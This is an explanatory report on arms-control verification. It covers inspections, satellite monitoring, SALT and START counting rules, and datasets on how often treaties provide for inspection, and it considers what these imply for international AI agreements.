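# On-site inspection and remote monitoring in arms-control verification, and what they imply for AI agreements

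## What counts as direct inspection, and what counts as remote monitoring?

Arms-control verification checks whether states are keeping the arms agreements they have signed, mainly through on-site inspection and remote monitoring. In an *on-site inspection*, foreign or international inspectors visit a base, factory or store that the agreement covers. *Remote monitoring* gathers evidence without anyone present, using satellites, distant sensors, or unattended instruments at the site. Much of the practical experience of inspection comes from treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated during the Cold War, according to *On-Site Inspections*, a paper from about 2005 by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. International agencies do similar work on civilian nuclear material and chemical weapons. Anyone drafting an international agreement on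 artificial intelligence faces the same choice of methods, applied to data centres and chips instead of missile bases and factories.

### Monitoring, verification, enforcement

*Monitoring* is collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. *Verification* is using that information to judge whether the party is complying. This distinction follows *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a London research centre. *Enforcement* may follow verification, but UNIDIR reserves the word for coercion by political pressure, sanctions or military force. A state that finds a violation also has milder options. According to the US Congressional Research Service's 2011 briefing *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, it can raise the matter with the other side, adjust its own forces to cancel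 the advantage, or in the extreme case leave the treaty.

To judge compliance, analysts sort the images and signals and compare sources, but some ambiguity usually remains. Political leaders then decide whether the ambiguous activity breaks the treaty and whether it matters. Better sensors do not help much if the treaty text is vague. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 each, but the two sides never agreed on which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that neither could confirm the other's.

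No verification system catches everything, and the usual standard requires only that a state would probably detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. A system that falls well short of certainty can still deter cheating, because a government considering it doesn't know which of its steps the other side will notice.

### The tools, from the least intrusive upwards

*National technical means*, or NTM, are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state uses to monitor other states without their help. American and Soviet satellites photographed each other's missile bases, and would have done so without any treaty. UNIDIR calls the term a euphemism for every source of information a state has, including its intelligence services, and notes that negotiators have tended not to define it. Several American-Soviet treaties included a *non-interference clause*,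 a promise not to obstruct the other side's NTM.

A *declaration* is a state's own report of its holdings, sites or activities. Under START, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side listed the numbers and locations of the weapons the treaty limited. *Notifications* keep declarations current. START required at least 24 hours' notice before a mobile missile launcher left its base to relocate.

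*Cooperative measures* are steps a state takes to make itself easier to observe from outside. Under START, for example, each side could require the other to bring mobile launchers or bombers out of their shelters and leave them in the open, where satellites could photograph them.

Treaty overflights bring cameras closer to the ground than satellites do, but unlike satellites they need the permission of the country below. Egypt and Israel accepted aerial surveillance under their Sinai agreements of the 1970s, and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 gave its members rights to fly over one another's territory.

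Inspectors also leave instruments at the site, such as cameras, motion sensors and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, seals stores of this material. Some seals contain a random fibre-optic pattern that changes if anyone tampers with them.

A *routine inspection* is a visit under a standing schedule or quota, without any accusation. START allowed ten a year just to check that missiles carried no more warheads than declared. Some routine visits come at short notice to give the host less time to hide anything, but even these don't imply suspicion. The procedure can be simple. Under Annex 1 to START's inspection protocol, inspectors checking a supposedly empty silo compared its coordinates with the declared ones, then looked in once the host had opened the door.

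A *challenge inspection* is one that a treaty party demands because it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for such inspections, but no member had requested one by about 2005, when the Arms Control Association paper appeared. In treaties with many members, the voting rule matters a good deal. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's governing body votes to stop it, while a "green light" rule requires that body to vote in favour first.

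In *portal monitoring*, resident inspectors continuously watch everything that leaves a factory gate. At Votkinsk in Russia, American inspectors X-rayed missile canisters leaving the factory to check that they held permitted missiles and not the banned SS-20.

The order at the top of this scale is debatable, because portal inspectors stay for years but see only what passes a gate, while challenge inspectors stay briefly but may enter rooms the host never meant to show anyone. Both raise what researchers call the *transparency-security trade-off*, in which access that proves compliance may also reveal militarily useful secrets. The standard remedy is *managed access*, rules that let inspectors check compliance while the host protects other secrets. For instance, a host may cover unrelated equipment or switch off certain computers. Similarly, operators of the X-ray machines for missile canisters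 had to keep the resolution too low to show sensitive design details.

### Where the line falls

Several verification tools, such as sealed cameras, fall between direct inspection and remote monitoring. Inspectors have to enter the building to install a sealed camera and return to service it, but it records for months at a time with no inspector in the country. UNIDIR and the Congressional Research Service classify by where the device is, so they count sensors at a site as on-site monitoring. *Verification and implementation*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, lists the IAEA's cameras under remote monitoring because it classifies by where the people are.

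An overflight is hard to classify for the opposite reason. Foreign observers may be on board, but they never set foot at the site. Fact-finding missions, which the United Nations sometimes sends after an accusation, are even harder to classify, because some amount to full inspections and others consist of interviews with witnesses outside the country concerned.

This report uses *direct verification* to mean checking by people physically present at the site. A visit to replace a camera's seal is therefore direct, and so is portal monitoring. The camera's recordings and overflights are remote. A drawback of this definition is that it groups a camera inside a weapons store with a satellite in orbit, although the host must consent to the camera and has no say over the satellite. Whether a check is direct is therefore a separate question from whether it needs the host's consent.

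Whether people are present is still the more useful dividing line, because people and instruments fail in different ways. An instrument can run continuously to a constant standard, and its designers can limit it to recording only the fact the treaty requires. But it can also raise false alarms, and the host may try to tamper with it. Inspectors are expensive and vary in skill, but they can notice things nobody briefed them to look for. As a result, a host planning to cheat is less sure what they will find, and even an honest host worries about what else they will learn.

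### A limit of 100 missiles

Suppose states A and B each agree to keep no more than 100 mobile missiles, and A wants to know whether B is complying. The numbers that follow are invented, but the tools' strengths and gaps are realistic.

A starts with its satellites, which can locate anything in the open fairly well. Counting is harder. Before START, the United States estimated Soviet missile production by observing the factories with its NTM. According to the Congressional Research Service, the estimates stayed uncertain because coverage was not continuous and because there was so much activity around the factories that analysts found it hard to tell vehicles carrying treaty-limited missiles from other vehicles. Suppose A's analysts estimate B's force at between 85 and 120. That range straddles the limit, so A has learned a lot about B but still can't tell whether B is complying.

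B now declares 96 missiles at four bases and one depot, with a serial number for each. A can't treat the declaration as proof, because B wrote it, but A can use it to concentrate its satellites on those five places. B also has to notify A when it moves missiles, so if A sees one on a highway and has received no notice, it can ask B about that missile.

A next asks B to bring out the launchers at one base, where the list gives 24. The satellite photographs show 24, which confirms the number of launchers at that base for a few hours. They don't show whether the canisters on the launchers hold missiles, or of what type. An overflight gives A a closer view and perhaps a better idea of the type of launcher, but an ordinary camera in an aircraft cannot photograph through a depot roof either.

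The depot supposedly holds 12 spare missiles. Inspectors count them, close the doors, attach a seal and leave. If the seal is intact six months later, A can be fairly confident that the 12 are still inside. The seal doesn't show that there were 12 to begin with, so its value depends on the inspectors' earlier count.

Routine inspection is the best way to establish how many missiles are at one site on one day, and of what type. Inspectors arrive at short notice, read the serial numbers and compare them with the list for that base. They can immediately spot a 25th missile or a serial number that belongs somewhere else. They learn nothing directly about the bases they did not pick, but B has to allow for the chance that they will pick one of those next time.

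Suppose A's satellites photograph a guarded shed that is not on the list and has a turning circle wide enough for a launcher. A challenge inspection can settle whether there are missiles in the shed, but only if A already suspects the site and B admits the inspectors before it has time to move any missiles out.

In portal monitoring, inspectors at the factory gate count every new missile as it comes out, so A no longer has to estimate the factory's production from photographs. They can't count missiles that left before they arrived, or the output of a second factory that B never declared. The first gap worried the United States during the START negotiations, because it did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built.

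So if B hid ten missiles in a tunnel before verification began, none of the tools is certain to find them. START required each mobile missile to be tracked from factory to destruction, but the Congressional Research Service acknowledges that a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some extra missiles could have succeeded. The risk of detection would have risen when the Soviet Union tried to mix the hidden missiles with the deployed force, where inspectors were reading serial numbers.

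### Checking a list and searching a country

B's declaration told A where to look, and it also changed what A has to prove. Without a list, A can demonstrate a violation only by finding 101 missiles, but once B has declared its missiles, finding a single unlisted one is enough, even if B's true total is 97 and within the limit.

UNIDIR makes the same point about tags, unique identifiers that the parties attach to each permitted weapon. Any untagged weapon is a violation, so inspectors can check a random sample for tags instead of counting the whole force. Suppose B has 120 missiles, 20 of them untagged and spread evenly through the force. Inspectors who examine ten at random have about an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one untagged missile. Without tags, examining ten missiles would not help them determine whether the total exceeds 100. A complete ban has the same advantage without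 tags, because any weapon found is a violation. This helped persuade the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to choose zero over a small permitted number.

The 85 per cent figure generously assumes that B cannot copy the tags and that it keeps any extra missiles among the permitted ones, where inspectors will encounter them. A careful cheat would keep them somewhere else. A system can therefore be good at checking declared sites and nearly useless at finding undeclared ones. IAEA inspections had this weakness for decades. According to the Arms Control Association, they were confined to facilities that states had declared, and some states exploited this loophole. A 1997 model protocol widened inspectors' access in states that accept it.

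Finding an undeclared site usually has to begin with evidence gathered from outside, which is a poor guide to what something is for. Satellites are poorly suited to detecting underground facilities or small-scale work inside a large complex, and a state can do illicit work at night or mix it with legal activity. Satellite images can also mislead. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council images of what he said were decontamination trucks at a presumed chemical weapons facility in Iraq. They were probably water trucks, according to the Arms Control Association, and UN inspectors had already seen them up close.

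## How many arms-control agreements provide for on-site inspection?

At most about a quarter of arms-control agreements provide for on-site inspection, on the best available data. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Researchers who used it in April 2026 found "verified compliance mechanisms" in 31 of the agreements by one account and 33 by another, or 24 to 26 per cent. The true share with on-site inspection is probably somewhat lower, because a verified compliance mechanism doesn't always involve a visit by an inspector.

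### The Uppsala database

The Alva Myrdal Centre's project description, *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, describes a dataset on verified compliance mechanisms. It is part of a database that the centre released in June 2024 and extended a year later. Magnus Öberg, who leads the project, and his colleague Siri Jansson have a forthcoming chapter that maps arms-control verification since the nineteenth century. The most detailed counts come from a two-day online research sprint, in which about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students analysed the data. They published short web articles, which aren't always consistent with one another.

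Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted all 128 agreements in their database into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, where someone other than the state concerned can confirm what it claims. The second is "demonstrated compliance", where states report on themselves and nobody checks. The third is consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure for resolving them. The lowest level, no oversight, is the largest group, at nearly 40 per cent, or about 50 agreements. If 31 to 33 agreements have verified compliance, roughly 45 fall into the two middle levels.

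Wan and colleagues describe verified compliance as compliance checked by an independent body with access rights, such as the IAEA. The database must use a looser definition, because in most of the mechanisms it lists, the parties check each other.

### Who does the inspecting

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements. The two parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms that belong to bilateral agreements. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, the parties do the checking in 53 per cent (about 20), a body created by the agreement does it in 26 per cent (about 10), and an existing outside body does it in 21 per cent (about 8). In total, the parties check each other in about 78 of the 99 mechanisms. If only mechanisms with an independent inspectorate counted, about 21 would remain.

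Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, found the same split, although they attributed the 99 mechanisms to 33 treaties. They suggest this is because two states can arrange to inspect each other, but a treaty with 190 members contains nearly 18,000 pairs, and nobody could organise inspections between all of them. Findings from a neutral secretariat are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

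Chennery and colleagues report that international bodies more often have access to whole areas, while states inspecting each other concentrate on closely examining particular items, such as a missile.

Only 13 of the mechanisms cover challenges, and international bodies run nine of those. Challenges make up about 43 per cent of the mechanisms that international bodies run, but only about 5 per cent of those that the parties run themselves. Chennery and colleagues take this as evidence that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. That may be right, but 13 is a small number, and several mechanisms can come from one treaty, so they aren't independent evidence. The dataset also records what agreements permit, which can differ from what the parties do. For instance, no state has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

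### Why a quarter is probably too high

Some of the agreements behind the headline figure do not appear to provide for on-site inspection. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from the database. If these are the same 31 that Chennery and colleagues counted, the headline figure includes the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and the Open Skies Treaty, which provides only for overflights.

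Andersson Sundén and colleagues also discuss two American-Soviet agreements of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Both relied on national technical means instead of inspectors. If the count of 31 includes all four agreements, removing them leaves 27, or 21 per cent of the database. Others may need to be removed too, since the mechanisms also include instruments that transmit data from a site. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international bodies use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states checking each other.

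The 21 per cent figure only illustrates how much the definition matters. A proper count would require going through the 31 or 33 agreements and recording which ones let people onto a site. None of the sprint articles gives such a count.

### Choosing a denominator

The share also depends on which agreements belong in the total. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on why rival states make arms agreements, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713. Dividing Uppsala's 31 to 33 by 225 gives about 14 per cent, but the two lists are incompatible. Vaynman includes agreements that victors imposed on defeated states, such as the Treaty of Versailles, under which Allied commissions inspected German disarmament in the 1920s. The Uppsala count leaves out those inspections because its mechanisms begin in 1959. In her earlier doctoral dissertation of the same name, Vaynman (2014) coded the information-sharing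 provisions of agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Those data would be a better basis for a long-run count, although she used them to study why states choose strong or weak provisions.

The denominator could also include failed proposals. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps compiled a dataset of all arms-control agreements proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. Including proposals matters because states may reject inspection before concluding a treaty, and a database of concluded agreements can't show how often that happened.

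This limits what we can conclude from one of the Uppsala findings. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examined whether states are slower to ratify agreements with more verification mechanisms. Agreements with more demanding verification had slightly fewer unratified signatures, but the relationship was not statistically significant. So strict verification does not seem to deter states from ratifying once they have signed. But states that it deterred earlier may never have signed, or may have negotiated the inspections out of the text. A smaller problem is that the database lists 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while current United Nations records show 25.

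The share of agreements that provide for on-site inspection is considerably higher when only certain kinds are counted. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers only nuclear arms control and examines three types of agreement in depth. A still narrower count includes only treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia limited their own nuclear forces or missile defences. Six such treaties entered into force: the ABM Treaty, SALT I, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START. Three of the six provided for on-site inspection. All six have since ended.

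The table below covers sixteen of the best-known agreements. It includes the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, which limited tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons, and the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

| Agreement | Year signed or agreed | Provision for people on site | Ever used? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
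| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Access to all areas and stations at any time | Yes, since 1963 | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Visits to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with notice | No | In force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Yes, routinely | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Inspection only by further agreement | No known case | In force |
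| ABM Treaty | 1972 | None | Not applicable | Ended in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | None | Not applicable | Expired in 1977 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | None | Not applicable | In force |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Short-notice visits and portal monitoring | Yes | Ended in 2019 |
| CFE Treaty | 1990 | Inspections of military sites under quotas | Yes | Russia left in 2023; NATO members suspended it |
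| START I | 1991 | Several types of inspection, plus portal monitoring | Yes | Expired in 2009 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1992 | None; overflights only | Not applicable | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Routine and challenge inspections | Routine yes, challenge no | In force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Inspection after a suspected explosion | No | Not in force |
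| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | None of its own | Not applicable | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Yes | Expired in February 2026 |
| JCPOA | 2015 | IAEA inspections, with extra access | Yes | United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

Eleven of the sixteen agreements provide for on-site inspection, if the Seabed Treaty's conditional clause counts. That is 69 per cent, nearly three times the share of agreements in the whole database with any kind of compliance verification. Famous agreements are unrepresentative, and someone who knew only those could easily conclude that inspection is normal. States have used the provisions in eight of the eleven. Of those eight, only the Antarctic Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention are still in force.

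Counting agreements understates how widely states have accepted inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention each have about 190 members, but each counts as one agreement, the same as a pact between two neighbours. Most of the world's governments have therefore accepted some form of international inspection on their own territory, even though most arms agreements don't require it.

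### Antarctica, the Moon and the seabed

A yes-or-no answer to whether a treaty provides for on-site inspection leaves out a lot, as three treaties on places where few people live show. Each bans certain weapons or military activities from a place before states can establish them there.

The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent. States that take part in its decision-making may name observers, who can go anywhere on the continent at any time. They can enter stations, examine equipment, and board ships and aircraft where these unload people or cargo. They can also observe from the air. Each party must announce its expeditions and stations in advance, and observers can check these declarations. The treaty doesn't limit the number of inspections, and the host can't refuse one. As written, this is one of the strongest inspection rights in arms control.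 States have used it for more than sixty years, though mostly to inspect research stations that had little to hide.

The Outer Space Treaty requires parties to open their stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to one another on a reciprocal basis. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that the two sides can consult about safety. No state has used this right. It doesn't cover satellites, so parties have no right to inspect for compliance with the treaty's best-known and most militarily important rule, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth.

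The Seabed Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. Other parties may observe activities there, provided they don't interfere. A state that still has doubts after observing must first consult the state responsible. If the doubts persist, the parties must cooperate on further procedures, which may include inspecting the object, though in effect any inspection has to be negotiated. As a last resort, a party can go to the UN Security Council.

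Anyone compiling a list could reasonably mark all three treaties "yes" for on-site provision, and the marks would mean quite different things.

### Scoring the strength of verification

A score could in principle capture these differences better than a count. Wan and colleagues built one in *Trust but Quantify*, the Composite Verification Intensity Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables:

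- the number of verification mechanisms, with a weight of 2.0
- the depth of access that inspectors get, also 2.0
- how automatic inspections are, as opposed to ones that a state can delay or reject, 1.5
- how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover, 1.5
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions on national technical means

The team gives the last two lower weights because it regards them as institutional architecture that does not directly verify anything. That is a strange description of national technical means, which provided nearly all the verification under SALT I.

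START I has the highest score, 58.69, followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the JCPOA (48.82). Open Skies scores 36.47. The Biological Weapons Convention (18.82), the Antarctic Treaty (17.35) and the Seabed Treaty (13.82) are near the bottom.

Few people who know the treaties would object to START I's place at the top of this ranking, since it combined detailed declarations with many kinds of inspection. The bottom of the ranking is a problem because the Antarctic Treaty, which gives observers free access to an entire continent, scores lower than a convention with no inspectorate. The gap is only 1.47 points, so a small change in the weights, which users can make in the team's online tool, might reverse it. But any sensible measure of intensity ought to put these two agreements far apart.

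The scoring method probably explains the result. It partly measures how elaborate a treaty's drafting is. The number of mechanisms and the coverage of phases have a combined weight of 3.5, the same as depth of access and automatic triggers together. A treaty with a long inspection protocol earns points for each separate procedure, while a single sweeping right earns few. The Antarctic Treaty puts its inspection right in one short article and has no stockpile that inspectors could follow through production, storage and destruction.

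The score also measures an agreement's written provisions rather than how they are carried out. Vladimir Putin announced Russia's suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, which effectively ended the treaty's inspections and notifications, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence research centre. The treaty's score stayed the same because its written provisions had not changed.

Wan and colleagues found that agreements on high-risk weapons score an average of 13.97 points higher for verification than those on low-risk weapons. There are large exceptions, which the team attributes to the politics of each negotiation. It also concludes that multilateral agreements produce weaker verification than bilateral ones for equally dangerous weapons. That conclusion deserves some caution, because the highest-scoring bilateral treaties have long American-Soviet protocols, which raise their scores.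 START I would outscore the Biological Weapons Convention under almost any choice of weights, but the ranking of treaties in the middle of the scale would depend on the weights chosen.

### From 1959 to 2026

The earliest mechanisms in the Uppsala data date from 1959, the year of the Antarctic Treaty. International inspectorates appear from the 1960s onwards, mostly under multilateral agreements. The American-Soviet treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites instead. All ten non-interference clauses and all seven prohibitions on concealment in the database come from bilateral agreements.

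Inspection expanded rapidly between 1987 and 1997. The INF Treaty opened American and Soviet missile sites to the other side's inspectors, and the CFE Treaty and START I followed within four years. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and the IAEA adopted its protocol for wider access the same year. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s. If their coding matches that of the other teams, more than half of the 31 to 33 agreements in the database date from that decade.

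They count no agreements with on-site inspection in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. The zero may be an undercount, because in 2006 five Central Asian states signed a nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty that requires them to accept IAEA inspections, including the wider access under the 1997 protocol. Whether that treaty counts depends on how a coder treats an agreement that relies on an existing inspectorate. Counting it would not change the general decline. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspections of its own, and none of the large agreements of that decade created a new inspection system.

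The INF Treaty ended in 2019, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, and Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in 2023. New START has also ended, so no agreement now gives foreign inspectors access to American or Russian nuclear weapons.

The number of visits has not collapsed in the same way, because most inspections have always been of civilian nuclear material, and those continue. The visits that stopped were the few that let one nuclear power count another's missiles and warheads. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. While it operated, New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

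## What can be verified without entering the other state's territory?

A state can verify limits from outside another state's territory when the limited objects are large, slow to build and usually in the open, such as battleships, missile silos and big radars. It has much more trouble with anything small, mobile or indoors, and with equipment whose civilian and military versions look alike. Negotiators who had no inspectors therefore limited what the other side could count from a distance, even when they cared more about something else.

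### Battleships in open yards

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of the great powers' large warships, but neither provided for inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, say this was because battleships were enormous, took years to complete and were usually built in the open, where spies and reporters could follow their progress. The British Admiralty thought inspection was plainly unnecessary for verifying the number of ships and the size of their guns.

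Tonnage was harder to check. The Washington treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and a 37,000-ton ship looks much the same from the quay. The Admiralty knew that espionage would miss small violations but could tolerate them, because a "large excess would be readily detected". The treaties held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They broke down after Japan openly gave notice that it would leave, which better verification would not have prevented.

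Coe and Vaynman turn this reasoning into a model in which one state may arm secretly and the other can watch only from outside. A deal without inspectors is possible if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

*S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most that a cheat can lose. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be once armed than if caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. In each period, λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds and τ is the chance that outsiders detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The factor δ discounts the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss and the right side is the expected gain.

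As an example with invented numbers, let *S* be 10, *G* 40 and *k* 1, and ignore discounting. For a battleship, suppose λ is 0.1, because building takes so long, and τ is 0.7. The expected loss is then 7.3 and the expected gain is 3, so cheating doesn't pay. For a weapon that a factory can finish quickly, suppose λ is 0.5. If outsiders are just as good at spotting the work, so that τ is still 0.7, the expected loss is 8.5 and the expected gain is 19, so cheating pays. Long construction times therefore matter as well as visibility, which helps explain why the same powers never agreed to limit their armies or air forces.

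In the model, everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as it is finished. This assumption is reasonable for a battleship but much less so for a missile in a tunnel.

### Counting silos instead of warheads

By the early 1970s satellites could monitor missile silos, as spies had earlier monitored shipyards. An earlier proposal to freeze missile forces had failed, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, to the superpowers' growing confidence in what they could monitor on their own. A US State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

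The talks produced the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement in May 1972. The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) limits launchers but does not limit the number of warheads. On land, a fixed launcher for an intercontinental missile was usually a silo, a concrete shaft with a heavy door that took months to dig and could not be moved. The missiles could be stored in any warehouse, and the warheads were hidden under the missile's nose cone.

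The parties agreed to start no new fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. The agreement gave no figure for either side's silos, so each side had to rely on its own count of the other's.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) credits satellites with ensuring compliance. That is fair for the number of silos, but the agreement left much uncovered. Both sides remained free to put several warheads on each missile, and both did. They agreed not to enlarge silos "significantly", meaning by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but not on what counted as a heavy missile. The United States dropped its proposal to ban mobile land-based missiles in order to get an agreement, and stated unilaterally that deploying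 them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The ABM Treaty limited defensive missiles and their launchers, and it restricted where each side could build large radars. Satellites could monitor these radars well because they were huge and took years to build. American satellites detected one that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it.

### Interference and concealment

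Article V of the Interim Agreement and Article XII of the ABM Treaty contain the same three promises. The first is that each side "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal" in a manner consistent with international law. According to UNIDIR, such references to international law are meant to rule out espionage. The wording therefore covered satellites but did not protect a spy at a missile base.

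In the second promise, the non-interference clause, each side agrees "not to interfere with the national technical means" of the other. A state that jammed, blinded or attacked a satellite monitoring its silos would break this promise.

A state could keep that promise and still put a roof over everything. The third promise is therefore not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". But this "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a yard that already built submarines under cover could continue. This seems to have worried the American delegation, which stated for the record that it attached particular importance to how the article applied to submarines being fitted out or berthed.

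### How SALT II turned a silo into a number of warheads

SALT II, signed in June 1979, tried to limit multiple-warhead missiles, still without inspectors. The US Senate did not approve it, so it never entered into force, but both sides largely observed its limits until 1986. The text is in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

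The treaty capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400 in total, falling to 2,250. Within that total, no more than 820 launchers could be for land-based intercontinental missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads. A satellite can photograph a silo door but not the missile behind it, so the negotiators agreed to assume the worst about what was inside:

1. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if some carried only one.
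2. If a type of launcher had been developed and tested for such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too, apart from those used for tests and training.
3. No existing type of land-based missile could carry more warheads than the largest number it had been tested with by 1 May 1979. For the Soviet SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18 these maximums were four, six and ten.

An analyst who identified an SS-18 silo could therefore assume ten warheads without knowing how many the missile actually carried. The treaty did not limit total warheads, but its rules implied a limit for this part of the force. No land-based missile could have more than ten warheads, so 820 launchers could hold at most 8,200.

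The assumed figures could be far too high. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but stated that it had never deployed the missile with more than three and had no plans to. Its 550 launchers for these missiles would account for 3,850 warheads at seven per missile, or 1,650 at three. Soviet satellites could not have shown which figure was closer to the truth, and the United States could have added warheads later to make up the difference.

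The rules worked only if different types looked different from above. New or substantially altered launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had to have external features that distinguished them from other launchers. Aircraft needed "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed whether they could do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft such features because they shared a design with one of its bombers. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the parties counted every launcher as a launcher for multiple-warhead missiles.

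SALT II also tightened the vague rule on silo size, limiting any increase to 32 per cent of the original volume. Widening a silo by 15 per cent increases its volume by about 32 per cent (1.15 squared is about 1.32), so the limit matches the upper end of the SALT I understanding. The treaty banned both rapid-reload systems for silos and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites, to make the launcher limits harder to evade. Either side could still store spares far away, where they would have been harder to find but slower to use.

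### Listening to missile tests

Because the warhead limits depended on flight tests, each side had to monitor the other's. A missile under test radios measurements, called telemetry, to its designers, and the other side can pick up the signals from ships, aircraft and ground stations outside the country. These measurements help analysts estimate the missile's weight and work out how it behaves in flight.

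The treaty's definitions required quite fine measurements. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile. A missile was "new" if it differed from existing ones by more than five per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly the weight of the payload it can deliver), or if it had a different propellant or number of stages. The treaty also limited how many times a missile could manoeuvre to aim and release a warhead during a test. Such a manoeuvre counted even if the missile released nothing, because otherwise a state could have practised releasing fourteen warheads while dropping only ten.

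SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification". The rule was weak because the parties had not agreed on which measurements verification required. A state could complain that it needed a particular signal, but doing so would reveal what its listening posts could collect and what they were missing. The agreed understandings on silos were more straightforward, because they banned silo shelters that impeded verification, and a satellite could photograph a shelter.

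Unlike SALT I, SALT II came with agreed figures. A memorandum recorded 1,054 American and 1,398 Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The parties were to update the data in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body where they could also ask about ambiguous activities and unintended interference with satellites. Neither side could check the figures through on-site inspection.

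### Are these clauses only bilateral?

Two multilateral treaties already protect national technical means from obstruction, so a multilateral AI treaty that did the same would not be novel. Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer otherwise because the Uppsala database lists non-interference clauses and concealment bans only in bilateral agreements.

The CFE Treaty had 30 parties by its 1996 review, according to documents hosted by NTI, an American security organisation. Article XV forbids parties to interfere with one another's national or multinational technical means of verification. It also bans concealment that impedes those means, except during normal training, maintenance and operations.

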